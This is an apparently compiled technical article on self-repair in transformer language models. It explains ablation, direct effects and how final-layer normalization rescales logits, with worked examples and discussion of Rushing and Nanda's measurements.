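# Layer normalization and sparse neuron sets as sources of self-repair in language models

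## Ablation, direct effects and how self-repair is measured

Removing one component of a language model often harms the output less than that component's own contribution would predict. This is called self-repair. Researchers found it through mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the internal components of a neural network compute. A standard tool in that field is ablation, which means overwriting one component's output, running the model again and seeing what changes. If the component added half a point to the score of the right answer, we would expect the score to drop by half a point, or by more if later parts of the model depended on it. Often it drops by much less. Measuring the difference requires a way to split the model's output into the contributions of its parts, and the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, allows this.

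### The residual stream and the logits

A transformer takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for being the next token. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities.

Work on self-repair relies on the description of this computation in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each token starts as a vector, its embedding. Every layer computes an output from the current vector and adds it to that vector. The running sum is called the residual stream. Since layers only add to it, the final stream equals the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers.

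Each layer has an attention part and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). The attention part consists of several attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. Programmers usually stack the heads' results and multiply them by one big matrix, which hides the fact that the heads work separately. Elhage and colleagues show that this is the same as multiplying each head's result by its own block of the matrix and summing, so we can consider each head's contribution separately. The MLP works on one position at a time and consists of neurons. Each neuron computes a single number from the residual stream, multiplies a fixed vector by that number, and adds the result back into the stream. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers, has 3,072 neurons per layer, and Llama-7B has 11,008.

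Two steps lead from the last residual stream to the logits. The final normalization divides the vector by a number proportional to its length. In the variant called RMSNorm, that number for a vector z with d coordinates is

σ(z) = √( (z₁² + … + z_d²) / d ),

and a learned constant then multiplies each coordinate. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the coordinates before dividing, and adds a learned offset afterwards. Next comes the unembedding matrix, which has one row per vocabulary token. The dot product of a token's row with the normalized vector is that token's logit.

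The possible sources of self-repair depend partly on whether a layer's MLP runs after its attention heads or in parallel with them. In most transformers the MLP runs after the heads and reads their output. In a parallel-attention model both read the same input, and the model adds their outputs together. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) writes such a layer as x + Attn(LN₁(x)) + FF(LN₂(x)), where FF is the MLP and each LN is a normalization of the layer's input. It used this design for speed, because it reduces communication between chips and had increased throughput by 15% in an earlier codebase. *Pythia* (2023), which introduced a family of small open models popular in interpretability research, adopted the same layout. GPT-J has it too, while Llama runs the two parts in sequence, as *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) notes. In a parallel-attention model, no later head or MLP reads the output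 of a head in the last layer. Only the final normalization and the unembedding follow it, so if self-repair occurs there, it has few possible sources.

### The direct effect of a component

Call the final residual stream r and the outputs of the components C₁, C₂ and so on, so that r = ΣCᵢ. Now hold the divisor of the final normalization at the value it took in the clean run, the forward pass without any intervention. With the divisor fixed, everything between r and the logits is linear, and the logit of the correct next token becomes a plain sum:

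logit = Σᵢ (w · Cᵢ) + b.

Here w is the correct token's row of the unembedding matrix, with the normalization's constants folded in, and b is an offset. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define the direct effect of component i as w · Cᵢ, which measures how much the component's own output raises or lowers the correct token's logit.

The direct effect leaves out a component's influence through other components. For example, a head can write a signal that doesn't affect the logits directly but determines which word a later head copies. Such a head may have a direct effect of zero and still be indispensable. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) defines the distinction in terms of causal inference. The total effect of replacing a component's output is the change in the logit when everything downstream can respond. The direct effect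 is the change when every other component is held at its clean-run value.

Both papers centre the logits before measuring anything, by subtracting the average logit over the whole vocabulary. Softmax depends only on differences between logits, so adding 3 to all of them changes no probability. But without centring, an ablation that raised every logit equally would look like a recovery of the correct token. Centring removes such uniform shifts, so the correct token's logit recovers only if it rises relative to the average.

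The sum above holds only if the divisor stays fixed and no other component responds to the ablation. Self-repair is measured as the difference between the summed contributions and the effect of an actual intervention. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) does not assume that the two match, because the final normalization and the interactions between components can both be nonlinear.

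### Zero, mean and resample ablation

*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that a transformer has no null value for a component's output. To remove a component, the experimenter therefore has to replace its output with some other value.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with a vector of zeros, which is an arbitrary choice. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) object that later components may rely on the missing component's average output as a constant offset. They also found zero ablation noisy in practice.

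Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a set of reference texts. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into this average and the deviation from it on the current text. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. What mean ablation removes therefore depends heavily on the reference texts. In a study of how a model picks the right name to finish a sentence, Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. The average retained the information that a name was due, but not which name.

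Resample ablation replaces a component's output with the output that the same component produced on a different text. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing*, a method for testing explanations of neural networks, argues for this option. The component may never produce a vector of zeros or averages, so later layers may respond to one unpredictably, making performance look better or worse than it should. Zero and mean ablation also remove variation that later layers may depend on, whereas a resampled output comes from a real text. Resampling adds noise, however, because a random replacement sometimes favours the correct token by luck. McGrath and colleagues drew replacements from 15 alternative prompts. On average, these brought the direct effect of the ablated layer to about zero, but the effect varied widely between replacements.

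(There are further options. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) uses the constant that does the least damage to the model's performance.)

Whether the choice of replacement matters depends on the experiment. When *Through the Looking Glass* removed the components that its method had marked as necessary for a prediction, the three replacements agreed to within seven percentage points. When it kept only those components and replaced everything else, the prediction survived in 33% of cases under zero ablation and in 3% under resampling. Work on self-repair also requires care because the three methods remove different amounts of the component's signal, and the amount varies from prompt to prompt. This is a central point of *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026).

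### Self-repair as a difference of two changes

The measurement takes two forward passes. The clean run gives the correct token's logit and the head's direct effect. The second run, with the head ablated, gives both numbers again. If nothing after the head responds to its loss, the logit changes by as much as the direct effect does. Rushing and Nanda define self-repair as whatever is left over:

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE,

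where Δlogit is the ablated logit minus the clean one, and ΔDE is the same difference for the head's direct effect. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reads repair in much the same way, as the gap between the measured output and a baseline in which nothing responds.

In their worked example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct token. After resample ablation, its direct effect is close to zero, because an output taken from an unrelated text is unlikely to favour this token. ΔDE is therefore about −0.5, but the logit falls by only 0.2. Self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, which means the rest of the model made up for 0.3 of the 0.5 lost by ablating the head.

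The signs trip people up, so here is that example again with four invented neighbours.

| Head's direct effect in the clean run | Change in logit after ablation | Self-repair | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | Nothing responded |
| 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.3 | Partial repair |
| 0.5 | +0.1 | 0.6 | Overcorrection: the token does better without the head |
| 0.5 | −0.9 | −0.4 | Downstream breakage |
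| −0.5 | +0.2 | −0.3 | Repair of a head that opposed the token |

The last row shows ordinary self-repair with the sign flipped. The head lowered the correct token's logit by 0.5, so removing it would raise the logit by 0.5 if nothing else changed. The logit rises by only 0.2 because the rest of the model offsets the other 0.3. "Repair" therefore means a return towards the clean output, whether or not that output was good.

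Downstream breakage also gives a negative number, but in this case the head was helping. The logit falls by more than the head's own contribution, presumably because later components did worse without its output as an input. Telling breakage from repair requires checking the sign of the clean direct effect. Rushing and Nanda do not count breakage as self-repair and leave it aside.

The definition gives one net figure per ablation, but removing a head can cause some later components to compensate while disrupting others. A measured self-repair of 0.3 might be 0.3 of repair, or 0.5 of repair offset by 0.2 of breakage. Separating the two requires examining the later components individually.

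### First sightings, and the trouble for ablation

Wang and colleagues found self-repair by accident in GPT-2 small. They were studying how the model continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and had found three attention heads that attend to the right name and copy it to the output. When they knocked out all three at once, the gap between the logits of the two names shrank by only 5%. Other heads had taken over the copying, and the team labelled the eight strongest of them backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a somewhat larger but still small loss for the same three heads, 0.28 out of a margin of 2.57, or about 11%.

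Wang and colleagues suspected that self-repair came from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network and so might teach it to cope with losses. McGrath and colleagues showed that dropout isn't necessary by finding self-repair in Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind model trained without it. They ablated whole layers on 1,209 factual prompts, and when the ablated layer was in the middle of the model, later parts restored roughly 70% of the lost logit. They use the term "Hydra effect", after the monster that regrows severed heads, only for attention layers that compensate for the loss. When later MLPs oppose the answer less, they treat that as a separate response.

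Gong and colleagues point out that ablation underrates both the main component, because something compensates for its loss, and the backup, because it does little while the main component is in place. Direct effects can also mislead. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in mathematical answers, found a head in the model Phi whose direct contribution of 2.89 exceeded that of every MLP layer. Ablating that head lowered the wrong sign's lead by only 0.46, and this effect vanished when the experiment was repeated. In Gemma, the study found late heads that made no direct contribution but whose removal affected the answer.

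Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, argue that an important head tends to stay visible under ablation because repair is usually partial. If later components make up for 70% of its contribution, the remaining 30% is often still large compared with the effects of other components. Rushing and Nanda add that a few components matter far more than the rest, so a search for the important ones will mostly find them anyway. Borderline components are easier to miss, and estimates of how much a component matters are less reliable. Rushing and Nanda leave open whether a head with a large direct effect is irrelevant when later parts of the model fully compensate for its loss, or important but backed up. An ablation score alone cannot distinguish between these interpretations.

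This accounting covers only direct effects on the logit of the next token. Rushing and Nanda call that a strong limitation of their work, because heads also have other effects, and a model may compensate for losing those in other ways. Within that scope, the missing 0.3 could come from one or more of three sources. Later attention heads can change their output, later MLP neurons can change theirs (including neurons that had been counteracting the ablated head), and the final normalization can rescale what remains.

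## Why dividing by a smaller norm restores a lost logit

The final normalization is the simplest of the three possible sources to analyse. It only divides the last residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length, and has no heads or neurons that could react to an ablation. If removing a head shortens the stream, the divisor shrinks too, and everything the other components wrote has a larger effect on the logits. This surprised Rushing and Nanda, who had expected heads and MLP layers to account for nearly all self-repair. Some algebra shows how large the effect can be and when it doesn't occur.

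### What LayerNorm and RMSNorm compute

For a vector x with d coordinates, LayerNorm returns

LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ) / σ + β, where σ = √( ((x₁ − μ)² + … + (x_d − μ)²) / d ).

Here μ is the average of the coordinates, and ⊙ means multiplying two vectors coordinate by coordinate. The model learns the gain γ and the offset β in training. (Real implementations also add a tiny constant under the root to prevent division by zero. It makes no practical difference here.)

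In *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, Zhang and Sennrich (2019) introduced RMSNorm, which removes β from the LayerNorm formula and removes μ throughout, including in σ. They suspected that LayerNorm helps training because rescaling the input doesn't change the output, and that subtracting the mean adds little. RMSNorm performed about as well as LayerNorm in their tests and cut running time by 7% to 64%, depending on the model. Qwen3, Gemma-3 and OLMo-3 use RMSNorm, according to *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026), so what follows applies to recent models as well as to GPT-2 and Pythia.

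Most of LayerNorm is linear, and we can move the linear parts into the weights on either side. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, list the subtraction of the average, the gain and the offset as parts that fold away like this:

- Subtracting the average removes the vector's projection onto the direction in which all coordinates are equal, as *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) shows. That direction never changes, so we can remove it in advance from the weights that write to the stream.
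- The gain multiplies each coordinate by a constant. Multiplying the matching column of the unembedding matrix by the same constant gives identical logits.
- The offset passes through the unembedding and adds a fixed number b to each token's logit, whatever the input.

The remaining step, division by σ, can't be folded into any weights because σ differs from one input to the next. It is also nonlinear. Doubling the input to a linear map doubles its output, but here it doubles both the numerator and σ, so the result stays the same. *further comments*, a set of notes on the interpretability library TransformerLens, calls this "by far the most irritating part of LayerNorm". The notes suggest that σ can usually be treated as a constant, but that it deserves thought when the components under study make up a good fraction of the stream's norm.

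*Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (2026) describes RMSNorm before the gain as a projection onto a sphere: the vector keeps its direction and loses its length. LayerNorm does the same after subtracting the average. From here on, r stands for the final residual stream with the average already subtracted if the model uses LayerNorm, and likewise for the outputs of the components. Write S for the divisor in the clean run and u for the correct token's row of the unembedding matrix with the gain folded in. Then

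logit = u · r / S + b.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) writes the margin between two candidate answers in the same form, as the sum of the contributions from the embedding, the heads and the MLPs, divided by a common divisor. Removing one component can change that divisor, and therefore how much every other component contributes to the margin.

### Deriving the rescaling term

Rushing and Nanda work through the case of a head in the last layer of a parallel-attention model, where only the final normalization is affected by a change in the head's output. If the head were in an earlier layer, later heads and MLPs would also read the altered residual stream, each through its own normalization.

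Let h be the head's output in the clean run and h′ the output that replaces it. The stream changes from r to r + ΔH, with ΔH = h′ − h, and the divisor changes from S to S′. Leaving out the offset b for the moment, the logit after the ablation is

logit′ = u · (r + ΔH) / S′

= u · r / S′ + u · ΔH / S′

= (S/S′) × (u · r / S) + (S/S′) × (u · ΔH / S)

= (S/S′) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE.

The third line multiplies and divides each term by S. The fourth uses two definitions: u · r / S is the clean logit, and u · ΔH / S is the change in the head's direct effect, since direct effects use the clean divisor throughout. Subtracting the clean logit gives Rushing and Nanda's formula:

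Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE.

If the ablation doesn't change the residual stream's norm, S/S′ is 1 and the logit changes by exactly ΔDE, with no self-repair. If the norm shrinks, S/S′ exceeds 1, and the term (S/S′ − 1) × logit adds back a small fraction of the token's whole logit, including the other components' contributions. S/S′ also enlarges the loss ΔDE, but a head's direct effect is usually much smaller than the full logit, so the gain outweighs the extra loss.

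One more step, which Rushing and Nanda do not write out, makes the formula easier to use. Self-repair is Δlogit − ΔDE, so in this case

self-repair = (S/S′ − 1) × (logit + ΔDE).

The expression in the last bracket is the logit the token would have after the ablation if the divisor had stayed at S. Normalization repairs the logit by scaling up this remaining value.

Division doesn't change the offset b, so for a LayerNorm model "logit" in these formulas strictly means the logit minus b. Ignoring this seems to cause only a tiny error. In GPT-2 XL, *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* split the effect of ablating attention heads on the margin between two names into separate terms, and traced a leftover of less than 0.004 logits to the offset.

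Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) derive the same split in *Surrogate Fidelity*, where they study how a model's answer changes when they delete part of the prompt. They separate the change into a direct term, which keeps the original divisor, and an indirect term, which comes from the change in divisor. Their indirect term is the repair formula above, apart from the sign convention. They point out that it can be nonzero even when the change to the stream has no component along the direction that determines the answer. Similarly, removing a head with a direct effect of exactly zero can still change the logit, because the head's output contributed to the norm of the stream.

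Whether this rescaling counts as self-repair depends on how "direct effect" is defined. Baroni and colleagues use the term for the change in the logits when they subtract a component from the final stream and let the divisor adjust. They call the version with the clean divisor "direct logit attribution". Under their definition the rescaling is part of the direct effect, so zero-ablating a last-layer head in a parallel-attention model produces no self-repair. The logit after ablation is the same under both definitions, which differ only in whether they hold the divisor fixed.

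### Worked examples

The rows below use invented numbers. In each row, an ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5, so ΔDE is −0.5. The clean logit and the ratio S/S′ vary across rows.

| Clean logit | S/S′ | (S/S′ − 1) × logit | (S/S′) × ΔDE | Change in logit | Self-repair | Share of the 0.5 repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.02 | +0.24 | −0.51 | −0.27 | 0.23 | 46% |
| 12 | 1.05 | +0.60 | −0.525 | +0.075 | 0.575 | 115% |
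| 12 | 0.99 | −0.12 | −0.495 | −0.615 | −0.115 | −23% |
| 3 | 1.02 | +0.06 | −0.51 | −0.45 | 0.05 | 10% |
| −4 | 1.02 | −0.08 | −0.51 | −0.59 | −0.09 | −18% |

In the first row, a 2% change in the divisor restores almost half of the logit lost with the head. A 5% change raises the token's logit above its clean-run value, even though the missing head had contributed positively to that logit. Full repair takes a ratio of 12/11.5, or about 1.043. With a clean logit of 3, a 2% change restores only a tenth of the loss, because the rescaling acts on a smaller logit.

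Rushing and Nanda give an example with two tokens. If their logits lie 10 apart, a ratio of 1.02 widens the gap by (1.02 − 1) × 10 = 0.2. For comparison, they regard a head's direct effect as significant in many models once it exceeds 1, and only on rare occasions does it reach 4. In terms of probability, an extra 0.2 logits multiplies the odds of the leading token against the other by about 1.22. (This leaves out the head's own contributions to the two logits. If those differ by 0.5, the answer changes by only 0.01.)

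### When the stream gets shorter

This argument depends on S being larger than S′, which the derivation doesn't guarantee. Rushing and Nanda's intuition is that components often write in similar directions, so a head's output tends to align with the residual stream, and removing it shortens the stream. A replacement output from an unrelated text is unlikely to align with the stream and restore its length. They expect the shortening to be greater on tokens where the head has a high direct effect, since other components are then probably promoting the same token.

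Their argument is verbal, but we can make it more precise by expanding the squared lengths, which goes beyond what their paper does. The ratio S/S′ equals the length of the old stream divided by the length of the new one. Let o = r − h be everything in the stream except the head's output. For zero ablation,

|r − h|² = |r|² − 2 r · h + |h|².

Zero ablation shortens the stream whenever r · h is greater than |h|²/2. Since r = o + h, r · h equals o · h + |h|², and the condition becomes o · h > −|h|²/2. A head whose output is orthogonal to the rest of the stream (o · h = 0) meets this condition. Zero ablation fails to shorten the stream only if the head's output opposes the rest of the stream strongly enough that o · h ≤ −|h|²/2.

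For resample ablation,

|r − h + h′|² = |r|² − 2 r · h + |h|² + 2 o · h′ + |h′|².

The replacement adds its own squared length, |h′|². If h′ is about as long as h, the two squared lengths cancel when we compare the new stream with the clean one. The new stream is then shorter only if o · h > o · h′, meaning that the original output aligns with the rest of the stream better than the random replacement does.

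Suppose the clean stream has length 100, the head's output and the resampled output each have length 20, and the resampled output is orthogonal to everything else. The ratio S/S′ is then as follows.

| How the head relates to the rest of the stream | Zero ablation | Resample ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Writes partly with it (cosine about 0.10) | 1.043 | 1.021 |
| Orthogonal to it | 1.021 | 1.000 |
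| Writes partly against it (cosine −0.10) | 1.000 | 0.981 |

With these numbers, zero ablation adds about 0.02 to the ratio whatever the head was doing. By the earlier example, that is enough to repair nearly half of a direct effect of 0.5 on a token with logit 12. Some of the self-repair measured with zero ablation therefore comes from the ablation method rather than from anything specific to the head.

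Mean ablation should usually fall in between. The squared length of an average output can't exceed the average squared length of the outputs, and it is much smaller when a head writes in different directions on different texts. If the outputs average to zero, mean ablation is the same as zero ablation.

Whether real heads write in line with the rest of the stream has to be measured. For one last-layer head, Rushing and Nanda found ratios above 1 on the great majority of the tokens it helped most, under all three kinds of ablation. They also cite earlier work showing that the stream grows roughly exponentially from layer to layer, so late-layer heads should add length to it.

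By contrast, when Chlenski and colleagues deleted parts of prompts on a benchmark of yes/no questions, the rescaling was 6.0% to 16.2% as large as the direct term and opposed it in only about half of cases. This is roughly what we would expect if the rescaling had no tendency to repair anything. A shortened prompt is still real text, so the norm of the residual stream it produces is presumably about as likely to be larger as smaller.

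### How much of a component's effect comes back

For a small component under zero ablation, we can turn the geometry into a formula for the repaired share. If h is short compared with r, we can drop |h|² from the expansion. Taking the square root then gives S′/S ≈ 1 − r · h / |r|², and therefore

S/S′ − 1 ≈ r · h / |r|².

Putting this into the formula for self-repair, and neglecting the head's direct effect next to the full logit, makes the repair about (r · h / |r|²) × logit. Dividing by the direct effect DE gives

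repaired share ≈ (r · h / |r|²) × (logit / DE).

The products r · Cᵢ over all components add up to |r|², so r · h / |r|² is the head's share of the stream's squared length. Direct effects add up to the logit (apart from the offset), so DE / logit is the head's share of the logit. Dividing the first share by the second gives the fraction of the head's direct effect that is restored. A head that supplies 2% of the squared length and 4% of the correct token's logit gets about half of its direct effect restored. If it supplied 4% of the squared length and 2% of the logit, the repair would be about double the loss.

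If the head's output is parallel to the stream, so that h = c × r with c below 1, both shares equal c and the repair is exactly complete. Removing h leaves (1 − c) × r, which points in the same direction as r, and normalization keeps only the direction. The head's direct effect, c times the logit, can be large, but zero-ablating the head does not change the logit.

Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026), in *READ*, reach the same conclusion through the gradient. Their subject is a video classifier that isn't a transformer, but it too reads its answer from a residual stream through a final normalization. In the notation used here, the gradient of the logit with respect to the stream is

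(1/S) × (u − (u · r̂) r̂), where r̂ = r / |r|.

This is the token's direction u with the part along the stream removed. Multiplying it by −h gives −DE + (r · h / |r|²) × logit, which is the first-order result again. In their model, the removed part is 32% to 44% of the length of u. They conclude that an input which only rescales the stream should get no credit for the answer, although a calculation with u alone would give it some. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) describes the counterpart in training, where the final normalization removes the component of the gradient that would change the last hidden state's length.

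Ignoring the normalization when ranking heads is therefore risky. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* leaves the normalization's derivative out of the heads' scores, arguing that in RMSNorm models the normalization acts almost like one common rescaling at each step, and checks this approximation empirically. By the gradient formula, the approximation is accurate for heads nearly orthogonal to the stream but gives too high a score to heads that write mostly along it.

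In one sense, complete repair is the average case. Suppose we shrink the output of every component, including the embedding, by 1%. Each direct effect falls by 1%, but the stream keeps its direction and the logits (leaving aside the offset) don't change, so normalization has repaired the entire loss. Heads that get little repair from normalization are therefore the ones that raise the correct token's logit efficiently, adding little to the stream's length. Choosing tokens on which a head has a high direct effect can raise or lower the fraction repaired. The head may align better with the stream on those tokens, which increases the repair, but we also divide that repair by a larger direct effect.

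The first-order formula is less accurate for larger components. In the table of lengths, the head orthogonal to the rest has r · h = |h|² = 400, so the formula predicts S/S′ − 1 = 0.04. The exact value is 0.021, because the |h|² we dropped (400) cancels half of the 2 r · h we kept (800). The problem was worse for Trędowicz and colleagues, because half of the blocks in their model moved the stream by at least 23.8% of its length, and the first block moved it by 97%. They replaced the single gradient with its average along the path from the stream before each block to the stream after it, which accounts for the normalization exactly.

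### What rescaling cannot restore

Dividing by S′ instead of S multiplies every token's logit by the same factor. The tokens therefore stay in the order the ablation left them, though the offsets might reorder near-ties. Suppose the correct token has a clean logit of 12 and a rival has 11.7, and the ablated head contributed 0.5 to the correct token and nothing to the rival. With the divisor frozen, the correct token drops to 11.5, below the rival. A ratio S/S′ of 1.05 then raises the two logits to 12.075 and 12.285. The correct token's logit is now higher than before the ablation, but the model still predicts the rival, whose lead has grown slightly, from 0.2 to 0.21.

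The rescaling changes the model's confidence, because larger gaps between logits make the probability distribution more sharply peaked. Some neurons in the last MLP layer appear to adjust confidence by changing the divisor.

Amplification also makes a negative centred logit more negative, which lowers a token that already scores below the vocabulary average. In the last row of the table of worked examples, the token starts at −4, removing the head lowers it by 0.5, and rescaling lowers it by another 0.09. Normalization repairs the logits of tokens that the rest of the model already scores above average.

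For the same reason, the size of the repair depends on which score the experimenter tracks. Rushing and Nanda track the correct token's centred logit. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* tracks the margin between the right and the wrong name, which in GPT-2 XL is only about 4.6 logits in the clean run. A given ratio S/S′ adds less to a small number than to a large one, so normalization should look less important there, and it does. With ten heads ablated, normalization provided 0.14 of the 0.97 logits of repair, and the other components provided 0.83. Normalization's contribution never exceeded 0.21 logits.

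Beyond about 140 ablated heads it turned slightly negative. Because the average margin stayed positive throughout, the formula suggests that the ablated stream had become longer than the clean one, though an average over prompts could hide other combinations. The ablated heads sit in many layers, and later components can respond to their removal, so the new length depends on what the remaining components write as well as on what the ablation removed. When other components respond, ΔDE in the formulas becomes the summed change in the direct effects of all components, and normalization rescales the resulting stream.

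## How much normalization restores on ordinary text

By the formula derived above, the final normalization's share of self-repair depends on how much the divisor shrinks when a head is missing and how large a logit the other components leave. Both values have to be measured on real text. Rushing and Nanda measured them for an ICML 2024 paper and arrived at a figure of about 30%. The paper variously describes this figure as a share of a head's direct effect, a share of its self-repair, and a share of cases. These are different quantities, and the calculation behind the figure only loosely matches the first and doesn't match the other two.

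### One head at a time, on a million tokens

Earlier studies had found self-repair on narrow sets of prompts. Rushing and Nanda tested whether it also occurs on ordinary text when only one attention head is removed. They resample-ablated heads one at a time on text from The Pile, the large and varied dataset used to train the Pythia models.

They did this in seven models: Pythia with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, GPT-2 small, medium and large, and Llama-7B. The Pythia models and GPT-2 small and medium processed up to 1 million tokens, while GPT-2 large and Llama-7B processed fewer. The newest model came out in 2023, and all seven are small compared with current models.

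A typical head has a sizeable direct effect on only a few tokens, so an average over all text would mostly reflect tokens where the head has little effect. Rushing and Nanda therefore kept only the 2% of tokens on which each head's direct effect was highest. Out of a million tokens, that leaves 20,000, selected separately for each head. The "correct token" is the one that came next in the text, whether or not the model gave it a high probability.

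The filter suits the question because there is little to repair where a head has little effect, but it means that most of the results describe heads where they have the most influence. One experiment on Pythia-1B didn't use the filter and averaged each head's direct effect and the change in the logit over all million tokens. Ablating many of the heads still lowered the logit by less than their direct effect. Some of these heads are in the last layer, where only the final normalization can have made up the difference, because Pythia-1B is a parallel-attention model.

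### Partial on average, erratic on single tokens

In all seven models, many heads in the later layers showed self-repair on their top tokens. Early layers often showed breakage instead, as expected given how much of the model depends on an early head's output. Heads in the same layer differed widely.

The repair was usually incomplete. Ablating a repaired head still lowered the correct token's logit by a small but noticeable amount on average.

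Self-repair was far less regular on single tokens than the averages suggest. Rushing and Nanda handpicked four heads in Pythia-410M and plotted each head's direct effect against the change in the logit when it was ablated, using 5,000 tokens per head. The points would fall on a line with slope −1 if nothing responded to the ablation, and on one with slope −0.3 if the model always repaired 70% of the loss. For L22H11 (layer 22, head 11) and L20H6, the points showed repair on average but scattered widely around any such line. On some tokens the repair was larger than the loss, so the model did better without the head. For L23H1 and L20H14, there was no clear relation between direct effect and logit change.

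McGrath and colleagues had already found this lack of correlation when they ablated whole layers. Rushing and Nanda had guessed that removing a whole layer was too drastic and that single heads would show a clearer correlation, but the single heads didn't. L20H14 puzzled them most because it has large direct effects. They suggest that the model may repair this head almost completely, so that ablating it barely changes the logits.

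L23H1's seemingly unpredictable behaviour could be the same simple rescaling acting on very different logits, though the paper doesn't give this explanation. Pythia-410M has 24 layers, numbered from 0, so this head is in the last one and the formula for last-layer heads applies exactly. If the correct token's logit varies between 2 and 20 from token to token, and S/S′ between 0.98 and 1.03, the rescaling term, (S/S′ − 1) × logit, ranges from −0.4 to +0.6. That variation is enough to hide the trend if the head's direct effects are mostly a few tenths of a logit.

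Some of the scatter isn't due to repair. The plots use the head's clean direct effect, but the loss from replacing the head's output also depends on the replacement's direct effect. That effect is near zero on average, but not on every token. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and its replacement contributes −0.3, the loss is 0.8. The self-repair figures use the actual change, so this doesn't affect them. The four heads were picked by hand, so they show how noisy repair can be, but not how many heads are like them.

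### How far the divisor moves

Rescaling repairs a positive logit only if S/S′ is above 1. Rushing and Nanda checked this for L11H2, a last-layer head in Pythia-160M, on its top 2% of tokens and under three kinds of ablation.

| Ablation of L11H2 | Tokens with S/S′ above 1 |
|---|---|
| Resample | 90.66% |
| Mean | 98.75% |
| Zero | 100% |

The order agrees with the geometry in the previous section, which implies that zero ablation should shorten the stream most and resampling least. The resample row is therefore the strongest evidence that the effect doesn't come only from deletion. Even so, the divisor didn't shrink on the remaining 9.34% of tokens, about 1,900 out of 20,000.

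Rushing and Nanda attribute the high ratios to the head's alignment with the rest of the stream, but differences in output length could also contribute. Selecting tokens on which a head has a large direct effect probably also selects tokens on which its output is long, so a replacement from random text will tend to be shorter. Suppose a clean stream of length 100 contains a head output of length 20, which is replaced with one of length 10, and both outputs are orthogonal to the rest of the stream. The stream shrinks to about 98.5 and the ratio is 1.015, even without alignment. The percentages are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

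They also measure how often the ratio exceeds 1, not by how much. The histogram for L11H2 covers ratios from about 0.96 to 1.06, so the changes are a few percent at most, which the worked examples showed is enough to matter.

L11H2 isn't a typical head. Rushing and Nanda chose it because it demonstrates the effect well, and the few other heads they plotted vary. Zero-ablating another last-layer head of Pythia-160M shortened the stream by around 5%, on text they had not filtered by direct effect. In GPT-2 small, zero ablation of L11H3 changed the divisor much more than the other ablations did, while for a different head in the same layer all three had similar effects. (GPT-2's last MLP runs after the last attention heads and can react to an ablation, so its ratios reflect more than the length of the missing output.)

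The clearest demonstration is a plot of direct effect against logit change for a last-layer head in Pythia-160M. The paper's text and caption number this head differently, but both place it in the final layer, where only normalization can cause self-repair. Under zero ablation, ΔDE is exactly minus the direct effect, so every departure from the line of slope −1 comes from the normalization divisor. On some tokens, ablating the head increased the logit even though the head's direct effect had been positive.

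We can work out when this happens. Leaving the offset aside, the logit after zero ablation is (S/S′) × (logit − DE), where DE is the head's direct effect. For a token with a positive logit, this exceeds the clean logit whenever

DE / logit < 1 − S′/S.

The right-hand side is the fraction by which the stream gets shorter. If removing a head shortens the stream by 5%, the logit rises for every token that got less than 5% of its logit from that head. For a token with a logit of 12, this happens whenever the head's direct effect is below 0.6. Someone judging the head by zero ablation alone would conclude that it was hurting those tokens. Rushing and Nanda also selected this head because it illustrates the point well, and they note that zero ablation isn't always so extreme.

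### Dividing the repair among heads, MLPs and normalization

For heads in earlier layers, later heads and MLPs can respond as well, so Rushing and Nanda needed a way to divide the credit. They write

self-repair = Σ ΔDE(later heads) + Σ ΔDE(later MLPs) + N,

where N is the part due to the final normalization. They measure the two sums and obtain N by subtraction, as whatever repair is left.

Crediting a remainder to one cause sounds risky, but here the algebra supports it. If the sums include every component whose output changed, the only thing they miss is the change in the divisor. Write D for the total change in direct effects, including the loss of the ablated head, all measured with the clean divisor S. The repair formula for a last-layer head then holds with D in place of ΔDE, and multiplied out it reads

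N = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′ − 1) × D.

The last product is a cross term. It is zero unless the components and the divisor both change, so it isn't due to either change alone. Rushing and Nanda measure direct effects at the old scale, S, in all their experiments, which includes the cross term in normalization's share. Measuring the changes in the components at the new scale, S′, would include it in the components' share instead.

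In an invented example, the clean logit is 12 and S/S′ is 1.02. The ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5, later heads restore 0.05, and later MLPs restore 0.15.

| | Changes at the old scale | Changes at the new scale |
|---|---|---|
| Ablated head | −0.500 | −0.510 |
| Later heads | +0.050 | +0.051 |
| Later MLPs | +0.150 | +0.153 |
| Final normalization | +0.234 | +0.240 |
| Change in the logit | −0.066 | −0.066 |

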